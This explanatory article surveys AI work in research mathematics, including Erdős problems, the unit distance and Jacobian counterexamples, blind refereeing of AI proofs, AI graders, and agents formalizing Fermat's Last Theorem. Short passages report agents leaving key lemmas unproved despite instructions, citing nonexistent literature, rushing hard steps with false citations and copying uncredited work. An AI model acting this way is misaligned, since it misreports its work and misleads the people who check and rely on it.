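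In the run shown in the paper, the model first guessed that the answer was no and wrote an outline. AlphaProof proved the bounds on A and B but not the main lemma, so the model split that lemma into smaller ones about nearby powers and the gaps they cause, all of which AlphaProof proved.

Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, or 2.5%. It tried every Lean statement of an Erdős problem that volunteers had added to Formal Conjectures, a public collection, by early February 2026, so DeepMind did not choose the problems. The collection does favour problems that are easy to state in Lean. The nine are separate formal statements from seven of Bloom's numbered problems. Two are variants of the main question, and Erdős never asked one of them. Two others are parts of Problem 12, open since 1970, and the answer to the second part implies the answer to the first. After DeepMind shared the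 solutions, it emerged that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would have settled both. The third part of Problem 12 is still open.

The proof for the first part of Problem 12 also shows that Lean accepts proofs with unnecessary steps. The task is to build a large set in which no number a divides the sum of two larger numbers, b and c. The agent arranged its set in widely separated blocks and used remainders to deal with numbers from different blocks. Within a block, all the numbers lie between P and 1.1P for some P, so b + c is less than 3a, and a can divide b + c only if b + c is exactly 2a. The agent excluded this case by choosing numbers so that no three are evenly spaced, which takes an extra construction in base 3. But b + c is already more than 2a because b and c are both larger than a, so the extra construction isn't needed.

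For the second test, Gemini picked 500 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and translated them into Lean. Eight dropped out because of a Lean upgrade. The agent proved 44 of the remaining 492 (8.9%), counting only those that people later confirmed were correctly translated and new.

DeepMind gives the cost as a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem. That figure leaves out the failures, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which of the 353 problems their system could solve was itself expensive. *h1* (2026) uses the same measure to report a newer agent's results on some of the same problems. All 16 of that agent's attempts at Problem 125 timed out, so its cost for that problem is undefined, even though the attempts cost money.

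The developers later ran the simple loop on the nine problems that the full version had solved and were surprised that it solved them all. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, Problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simple loop with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. This suggests that most of the ability came from the large language model and Lean's error messages rather than from the elaborate search. The simple loop ran only on problems already known to be solvable, so the comparison can't show whether it would have found nine solutions among the 353.

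Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at how the agent failed. It often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, then left that lemma unproved with a `sorry`. It kept doing this even when told not to. In other cases it left out a lemma's proof, claiming that the result was already in the literature when no such result existed. A reader of a prose proof might well have accepted that citation.

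### Problem 728

Hobbyists were also trying these problems with public chatbots. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price started in December 2025. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was open, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, which he presented as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had already settled it in a 1977 paper.

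Their next candidate held up. Problem 728 is about factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. When a + b is no larger than n, a!b! always divides n!. Erdős and his co-authors let a + b exceed n by some amount k, put an extra factor k! on the other side, and asked how large k can be. For example, 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440, with k = 5 + 3 − 6 = 2. The theorem, as Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, states it, is that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and ½ there are infinitely many examples with

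C₁ log n < k < C₂ log n,

where a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n.

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The question is then whether one binomial coefficient, C(m + k, k), divides another, C(2m, m). In the small example, m is 3, and 10 divides 20. One number divides another if no prime appears more often in the first number's prime factorization than in the second's. Ernst Kummer proved that a prime p appears in the factorization of C(2m, m) as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. In binary, 3 is 11, and 11 + 11 = 110 takes two carries, which matches the two factors of 2 in 20.

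For a typical large m, a good share of the digits are large enough to cause a carry, so each small prime divides C(2m, m) many times. The argument can fail if m has unusually few large digits, or if one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail in either way for any prime up to 2k. Larger primes cause no trouble. When M is large, there are fewer failures than numbers in the range, so some m must work.

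On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a formal proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in prose, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had translated it into Lean. But the problem was vaguely worded on Bloom's site, and without further conditions it has easy solutions, for instance with a and b very large. People on the forum agreed on what Erdős had probably meant and decided that Barreto had a partial result. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument also worked for the agreed version. By 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version.

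People then had to check whether the result was new. KoishiChan, a forum member who had found earlier solutions to several other problems credited to AI, found none for this one. Carl Pomerance, an expert on such questions, said a few days later that he could get a similar result by modifying his own 2015 paper, and wrote it up. His method needed a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. In a post, Tao called the result a milestone and said the problem had been solved "more or less autonomously", but noted that similar results by similar methods existed. A literature search can't settle how much a model is recalling from its training data. In a discussion of an earlier Aristotle proof in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), one participant asked how anyone could measure the proof's distance from the training data when companies keep that data private.

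AI systems solved two more problems, 729 and 401, by 11 January. Forum members soon noticed that modified versions of the same argument would prove both, so the three new solutions rely largely on one idea. Another problem credited to AI that month, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

Boris Alexeev, a mathematician on the forum, simplified the formal proof of Problem 728 by running Aristotle again. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to turn it back into readable mathematics, and checked the result by hand. Translating a formal proof back into prose can reveal changes made during formalization. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof by ChatGPT that relied on a rule for matching objects, which had to give different outputs for different inputs. After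 Aristotle formalized the proof, the human authors noticed that the rule sometimes gave the same output twice. This confused them, because Lean had accepted the proof. When they translated the Lean code back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked, and they used the new rule in their paper.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Barreto's first proof of Problem 728 was correct, but it answered a question that the forum decided Erdős had not meant. This happens often. DeepMind's January 2026 study of 700 Erdős problems, described earlier, graded 200 AI-written proofs and found 63 correct. *LeanMarathon* (2026), about a system that formalizes research papers, reports from the same study that only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". The other 50 were valid arguments that did not settle the intended problem. Requiring a complete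 Lean proof would expose the 137 that were wrong, but Lean would still accept a valid proof of a misread problem. A complete Lean proof therefore does not ensure that the intended problem has been solved, although *LeanMarathon* suggests that it does.

Nexus ran into the same trouble with the word "density". A set's natural density is the limit of the share of numbers it contains as one counts further, if that limit exists. The even numbers have density ½. For some sets the share keeps rising and falling, and mathematicians then use the lower density, the lowest level the share keeps returning to, or the upper density, the highest. The original statements of Problem 125 and the first part of Problem 741 said only "density", and the formal versions used natural density. That can make a problem too easy, because one can show that a set does not have positive natural density by showing that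 the share has no limit, without establishing much about how small it gets. After Nexus found proofs of these versions, the wording changed to "lower density" for 125 and "upper density" for 741. Nexus then solved the corrected versions as well.

In another case, Nexus solved a question from a list by the mathematician Ben Green about two families of functions, for functions that take real values. Green told the team that he had meant complex values. The agent couldn't solve that version unaided. Numerical experiments then suggested a possible counterexample, a group with only three elements, and the agent proved that it works.

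DeepMind guarded against misstatements mainly by having experts compare the Lean statement with the original problem after every solution. This meant people had to examine only nine statements closely rather than 353, but it could find errors only in problems that the agent solved. A misstatement that made a problem harder or impossible would have counted as a failure by the agent.

For the number sequences, the agent also had to prove test lemmas before starting on a conjecture. These lemmas confirm that the formal definition produces the first few terms in the encyclopedia. The Isabelle definition of "prime" that allowed no primes would have failed such a test. The test covers only the definition of the sequence, and the conjecture about it may still be misstated, so people reviewed the conjectures as well.

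The agents turned out to be good at exposing faulty statements, because a misstated problem is often easy to solve. A quick proof of a problem that has resisted experts for decades is therefore a reason to reread the statement before announcing a result. Many people do this rereading in public on Bloom's site, and they caught the errors involving Problems 333 and 728 within hours or days.

### Success rates and the public record

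On 3 August 2026 Bloom's site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open. Tao's page records how AI contributed to each solution, since "solved with AI" can mean anything from finding an old paper to writing the whole proof. In early 2026 the solutions with the least human involvement were mostly short and used standard techniques. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that most new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots rather than from AI companies. Nobody knows how many attempts those people made, so their success rate is unknown.

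In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a benchmark that comes closer to a fair measurement (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Bloom chose 68 open problems for it that he considered important and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof that passed comparator. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more.

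| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind study, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% | Quanta Magazine |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 sequence conjectures | 44 | 8.9% | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 3% | Epoch AI |
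| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 hard Erdős problems | 5 | 7% | Epoch AI |

The rates are not directly comparable because the problems differ so much in difficulty. The first row leaves out nine problems for which the DeepMind study found old solutions. Astra's 3% is more impressive than Nexus's 2.5%, since Bloom had selected the problems Astra attempted for being hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom also gave every model the same problems and budget, which the companies did not do for the results they announced themselves.

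Epoch AI also reports the cost of failed attempts. Astra's two successful benchmark runs cost $218 and $247, but running it on all 68 problems cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. With the extra attempts included, the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in total. Astra solved some problems reliably. It disproved Problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271. Most of the others remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

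The benchmark may still underrate the models, because they must both find a proof and write it in Lean. A prose proof can cite a deep theorem in one line, but if Mathlib lacks that theorem, a formal proof must first build it from what the library contains. Some of the best AI results of spring 2026 therefore began as prose. Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, got a solution to Problem 1196 from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. The problem concerns sets in which no number divides another. By his own account, Price does not know enough to verify such proofs, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who can. In May, Tao and other specialists joined them as co-authors of the paper on Problem 1196. OpenAI announced its counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture the same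 month.

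## The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures: AI results checked by people

Put n points anywhere in the plane and count the pairs that are exactly 1 apart. In 1946 Erdős asked how large this count can get. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n, but a rescaled grid does better. From a point with whole-number coordinates, one can reach another at distance 5 by going 5 along an axis, or by going 3 one way and 4 the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 directions in all, so a grid with spacing 1/5 has about 6n pairs at distance 1. Longer distances can have more directions (√325 has 24), but they only fit into larger grids. The best compromise gives

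n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, although very slowly, the exponent sinks towards 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The count would have to fall below n raised to any fixed exponent above 1, such as n^1.001, once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ greater than zero, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance. OpenAI was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, soon showed that 0.014 works. The best upper bound is still a constant times n^(4/3) (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound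 of the unit distance problem*), so nobody knows the true exponent.

### The construction

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i² = −1. Its many directions come from factoring primes. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. This number is at distance 1 from zero, so adding it to any point moves that point by 1. Erdős got more such numbers by using more primes, but each extra prime requires a larger grid.

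The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. A number field is made by adding new numbers, such as √5, to the ordinary fractions, and the proof uses an infinite sequence of ever larger fields. In a large field, one prime can split into many pairs of factors. With f pairs, there are 2^f ways to take one factor from each pair and multiply them. Comparing two of these products can give a unit number, as comparing 2 + i with 2 − i did, so the number of directions can grow exponentially with f.

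Each number in such a field has f complex coordinates. The proof takes a lattice of these numbers and keeps the ones whose coordinates all stay below a fixed size. The number kept, n, also grows exponentially with f. Suppose there are 2^f unit numbers and 1,024^f points. Since 1,024 = 2^10, each point has about n^(1/10) partners, and the total is about n^1.1 however large f is. The real gain is much smaller, partly because some partners of points near the edge fall outside the set. The proof then plots one coordinate of each number as a point in the plane. The fields are of a type in which a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so adding a unit number never moves a point far in any coordinate.

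Bigger fields are also more complicated, which could cancel the gain. Two products give a unit number only if they belong to the same class, and a field can have a huge number of classes. The model addressed this with Golod–Shafarevich theory, which number theorists use to build infinite towers of fields of limited complexity. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Their fields have at most r^(2f) classes, where r = 510,510. The prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and allowing powers up to k gives (k + 1)^f products. They take k to be about 6r³, so the products far outnumber the classes. This yields an exponent of 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which is barely above 1 but enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

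### How people checked it

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of these towers, whether the proof was correct. Litt writes that he soon decided that it was. He and eight other outside mathematicians then wrote the *Remarks*, which contain a complete proof and a comment from each of them. The paper should not be counted as nine independent checks, because Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, says in his comment that he lacks the background to assess the number theory in detail. But the proof takes only a few pages, so other number theorists can read it. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument.

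They also improved the argument. The model had used several primes at once, and Sawin noticed that one is enough. The group found that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built towers with stronger properties than the proof needs, which made part of the model's reasoning unnecessary. Sawin also tried the method on two related problems, counting distinct distances and counting unit distances in three dimensions, and explained why it faces serious obstacles in both. A formal proof followed within weeks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of 14,831 lines. It assumes two older theorems about the towers, which were accepted after people compared their statements with the sources.

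According to Sawin, nobody had found the construction before because the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one bigger field and let the grid grow. That gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying fields, but kept their size bounded because growing ones seemed too hard to control. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who read the proof could have found the counterexample in about the same amount of time if anyone had had a reason to bring them together.

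Gowers first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that AI had disproved it, since he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things, without a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

### A counterexample that needs only arithmetic

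In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual post on X. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5, after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* discusses the post.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers using only addition and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and subtracting y² from the first output undoes it. To test whether a map is reversible near a given point, mathematicians combine the rates at which each output changes with each input into one number, the Jacobian determinant. In the example, the rates are 1 and 2y for the first output and 0 and 1 for the second, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. If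 the determinant isn't zero at a point, different inputs near it have different outputs. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original.

A counterexample is therefore a map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output. Alpöge's map, with the letters changed, is

```
F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),
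               y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),
               2x − 3x²y − x³z )
```

When x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2, both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also give (−1/4, 0, 0). F therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points. The determinant combines nine rates of change and is tedious to work out by hand, but computer algebra software quickly shows that everything cancels except the constant −2.

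Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July 2026. Lean versions appeared at about the same time.

Terence Tao estimated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a blind search for the map would almost certainly fail. The determinant of such a map could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them have to be zero. Three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

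Tao then explains the map in terms of multiplying polynomials. The product of a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q is a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any one of them could have come from L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same product. These are the three colliding inputs. If L and Q share no root, the root belonging to L can still be identified after a small change to the cubic, so the multiplication is locally reversible. Fixing the scale and one coefficient of the cubic leaves a curved three-dimensional set of pairs, which turns out to have ordinary coordinates x, y and z. Tao verifies this last step by calculation and says he has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. The Jacobian conjecture is still open for two variables.

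### How often prose proofs are right

Most theorems can't be checked by plugging in three points. Checking the proof means reading it, as people did for the unit distance conjecture. Wood warned that a success like that one doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects it will often be "easier for AI to convince humans it has a proof" than to find a correct one.

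The olympiad results of 2025 were an early measurement, but those problems are meant for school students. A fair test of research mathematics needs questions whose answers are known but unpublished. *First Proof* (2026) collected ten of these in February. Anyone could try them for a week, and nobody formally graded the results. The Harvard Department of Mathematics said that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, then changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis.

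Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the next round themselves in *First Proof Second Batch*. Four AI systems had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help. Each problem had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs, with two or three referees per proof, and did not know which system had written each one. A proof with a gap could still pass if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without sending the correction back for review. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that passed.

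The referees repeatedly found that the proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed through the hard ones, with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. In one case, two key lemmas were attributed to the literature, but neither seemed to be in the papers cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of them. A reader short of time should probably start with the step the proof covers most briefly.

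Three systems correctly solved a problem about folded strips, but their proofs adapted a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without giving him proper credit. Two of the proofs even kept the paper's labels. One referee, evidently Schwartz, noted that one bibliography included older papers on the subject and found it "pretty shocking that mine is not."

In October 2026 First Proof (2026) published a third round, with five systems and ten problems whose known proofs ran to at most 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a blank answer scored zero, so a bad proof was worse than none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the numbers correct, meaning a score of at least 0.5:

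| System | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic system built mainly on GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean, another academic system | 4 |
| Siege, Anthropic's system using Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each got two more problems right than in the second round. But the problems and the scoring had changed, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining the two rounds into one success rate. A score of 0.5 also allows small errors. Astra's ten attempts cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, so ProofCouncil's two extra correct proofs were expensive. Siege declined to answer five problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct.

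Ten problems are a small sample, and all had fairly short proofs that somebody already knew. Error rates on open problems may well be higher. Days after OpenAI released hundreds of papers, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired in *On mass-produced math*. Such counts are a poor substitute for grading because they include only the errors that readers have caught.

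### AI systems as graders

First Proof needed 30 experts to grade at most 50 proofs. AI graders are much cheaper, but earlier ones were too generous. In *QEDBench* (2026), a test on university-level mathematics, some AI judges gave average scores up to 0.36 higher than human graders, on a scale where the best solver averaged 0.91. AI graders also often get help that is unavailable for open problems. The instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) include a correct reference solution and a marking scheme, along with a warning about solutions that "pretend" to be correct.

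Using several graders can hide failures. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a panel of three models that unanimously rejected a false proof. Two had found real errors, but the third had never read the proof. Its connection had failed, and the software recorded the failure as a rejection.

Human verdicts are not perfect either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for AI graders from the proofs in the second First Proof round, leaving out one system whose proofs were full of errors. The referees agreed about only 16 of the roughly 30 remaining proofs, and 13 of those 16 contained errors.

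The largest recent comparison comes from the Ramanujan Challenge, which a group at the Technion in Haifa ran in July and August 2026. Anyone could enter and use any AI tools. The group posed two open conjectures and eight formulas that it had proved but not published. One of the formulas sets an infinite continued fraction equal to 6/(3 − π). The fraction's first three levels give −42.37508, which is correct to five decimal places. Entrants could therefore be confident that the formulas were true, and only the proofs were in doubt.

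*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged 137 proofs of the eight formulas and found 54 correct, 30 partial and 53 with major issues. Only one person graded each part of an entry, with some help from AI, and entrants chose what to submit, so these numbers don't measure any particular model.

Three smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then graded the same proofs. They gave the same verdict as the human reviewer 66% of the time and marked down 28% of the correct proofs. They passed about 12% of the flawed proofs. These errors made up only 7.1% of all their verdicts because many of the proofs were correct. Of all the proofs they passed, one in five was flawed.

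Sorani and colleagues also gave the models summaries of each proof and its accompanying code, with a list of conflicts between the two. The models then passed only about 8% of the flawed proofs, but marked down 36% of the correct ones, and overall agreement fell to 63%. For code, however, agreement rose from 54% to 63%. The only code that the human reviewers accepted as a complete proof was in Lean, and none of it contained a `sorry` or an added axiom.

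### What a grader's approval is worth

The same grader can be reliable on one set of proofs and nearly useless on another. For example, a hypothetical grader might check 2,000 proofs, passing 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

| Right proofs in the set | Right proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Share of passed proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 95 | 190 | 67% |
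| 1,000 (50%) | 950 | 100 | 9.5% |

When only 5% of the proofs are right, wrong proofs are so common that the few the grader misses outnumber the right ones it passes. A second grader with the same error rates would cut the share of passed proofs that are wrong from 67% to about 17%, but only if its errors were independent of the first grader's. Two language models may well pass the same wrong proof because it is fluently written.

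A rate of 5% is realistic for open problems. In the Erdős tests described earlier, AI systems solved between 0.6% and 9% of the problems they tried, and a model that always writes something will produce a wrong proof for nearly all the rest. When a model can decline to answer, as Siege did, a larger share of the proofs that reach a grader are right. Companies announce solutions without saying how many problems they tried, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator", so outsiders usually can't work out the share of right proofs.

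## Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups: known proofs formalized by AI

A language model's approval is weak evidence when most of the proofs it reads are wrong. This problem hardly arises with a famous theorem, because mathematicians already believe the result and Lean checks every step of the formalized proof. The obstacle used to be the labour required. After formalizing the four colour theorem, Georges Gonthier led the formalization of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a 1963 result about finite groups, which took more than six years.

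In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to formalize six problems each, three with early AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of a correct result by about 30 percentage points but did not save a significant amount of time. The experiment took place before coding agents, which can work on their own for hours, were widely used.

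### The prime number theorem and sphere packing

The prime number theorem says that x/ln x approximates the number of primes up to x, with the ratio of the two tending to 1 as x grows. For x = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 72,400, and the true count is 78,498. Math Inc.'s formalization of the theorem in September 2025 still needed human help.

Formal proofs of Maryna Viazovska's sphere packing theorem in eight dimensions and its extension to 24 followed early in 2026. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), people did much of the preparation. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project in 2024 that produced a blueprint, a detailed plan of the eight-dimensional proof, and began translating it into Lean. Math Inc.'s system, Gauss, then finished the eight-dimensional proof in five days and formalized the 24-dimensional one in two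 weeks.

EPFL, Viazovska's university, presents this as a collaboration. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write that Math Inc. "tried to hijack" the project. The original team carried on with its own version of the eight-dimensional proof. It found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than it was worth, so it threw the code away and started again, still with a lot of help from AI.

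### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard had a new five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. His project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, as Asher (2026) notes in *Formalize everything, now!* On 7 August 2026 a small team at Anthropic started dozens of Claude agents on formalizing the entire proof. The agents finished on 17 August, and Anthropic published the result on 4 September.

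The proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. These numbers define a curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve must come from a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Every modular form has a level, which roughly measures its complexity. A theorem of Ken Ribet, combined with a result by Barry Mazur, shows that a related form of level 2 must also exist. There are no such forms of level 2, so the equation has no solution.

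Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, built the Prove2Me platform with his group at Columbia University. The platform stores the plan outside the agents, as a graph of theorem statements.

An agent working on a hard statement writes several easier ones and proves in Lean that together they imply it. The easier statements go into the graph, and other agents can start on them at once. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent can use a lemma before anyone has proved it, and Lean doesn't have to recompile the lemma's proof each time. The platform also stores a description of each statement in ordinary language, which helps agents find results they can reuse. Once Lean has accepted proofs of everything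 a statement depends on, the platform marks that statement as proved. At 10 pm on the last evening, an agent proved the final open lemma, and within seconds the platform had marked the statements that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean will never accept a proof of a false lemma, but agents can spend days trying to find one, and anything they have built on the lemma is useless. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before work on it started. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, includes a mistake from the last evening. A reviewing agent had approved a lemma about maps between geometric objects whose points can be added together. In effect, the lemma was that two maps are the same if they agree after multiplication by r. This can fail, as it does on a clock face,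 where doubling either 3 or 9 gives 6 o'clock. The two maps in the lemma could likewise differ by a shift that disappears on multiplication by r. Another agent objected, and the reviewer rechecked its argument and withdrew its approval. That morning an agent had caught a different false lemma by computing a case that the first reviewer had only reasoned about.

The agents' time estimates were much too long. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents planned one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. They expected another step to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part in a different form.

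Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem, though Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. The agents built on a great deal of human work. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had already organized the argument, the opening steps followed the blueprint from Buzzard's project, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and another one. The whole proof uses Mathlib. It has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, in 13 million lines of Lean. By Anthropic's count, the agents generated about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 per line.

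The mark on the platform did not yet establish that the theorem was proved, because Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the lemmas it uses. If one agent proved A from B and another proved B from A, both proofs would pass even though neither statement had been proved independently. The team therefore planned to recompile the whole collection elsewhere and check that the dependency graph contained no cycles. The final version uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the theorem, and the external checker nanoda also accepted it.

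Anthropic also asked Buzzard to look at the code. He writes on the Xena Project blog that his computer quickly ran out of memory, and that he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. Asher says the build took about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine, and comparator took another 15 hours. In principle anyone can recheck the proof, but few mathematicians have a computer that can do it.

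Asher also used pairs of AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers it cites, with the second agent challenging the first one's report. He found that the code often proves a theorem only for Frey curves, or in a different form from the original, but none of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error in the papers or the code. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* summarizes Buzzard's verdict as being that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalization can now do.

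### What it costs now

Smaller formalization projects no longer need a company's backing. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, lists what he and his collaborators had formalized in the previous two or three weeks. One was a well-known theorem about how badly solutions of the equations of fluid flow can behave, which took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines of code. His own 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. In April he had not expected to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year.

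Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to produce, in three days, a formal proof of Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor give a basic set of prompts that they say works for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib. In February and March they had to design special workflows for this, but by November these were largely unnecessary.

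The condition about Mathlib is serious. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, with formal statements written by mathematicians. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked. Building missing material can also make a formal proof much longer. The formal disproof of the unit distance conjecture mentioned earlier, which assumes two older theorems, is about 15,000 lines long. Asher reports that a version that assumes nothing beyond Lean's axioms took 1.2 million lines.

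### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another gives a third, and each can be undone. The rotations of a cube are an example. Any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations, so there are 24 of them. Finite groups break down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers factor into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups:

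- the cyclic groups of prime size, such as the rotations of a regular pentagon;
- the alternating groups, made up of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps;
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, which mathematicians construct over finite number systems;
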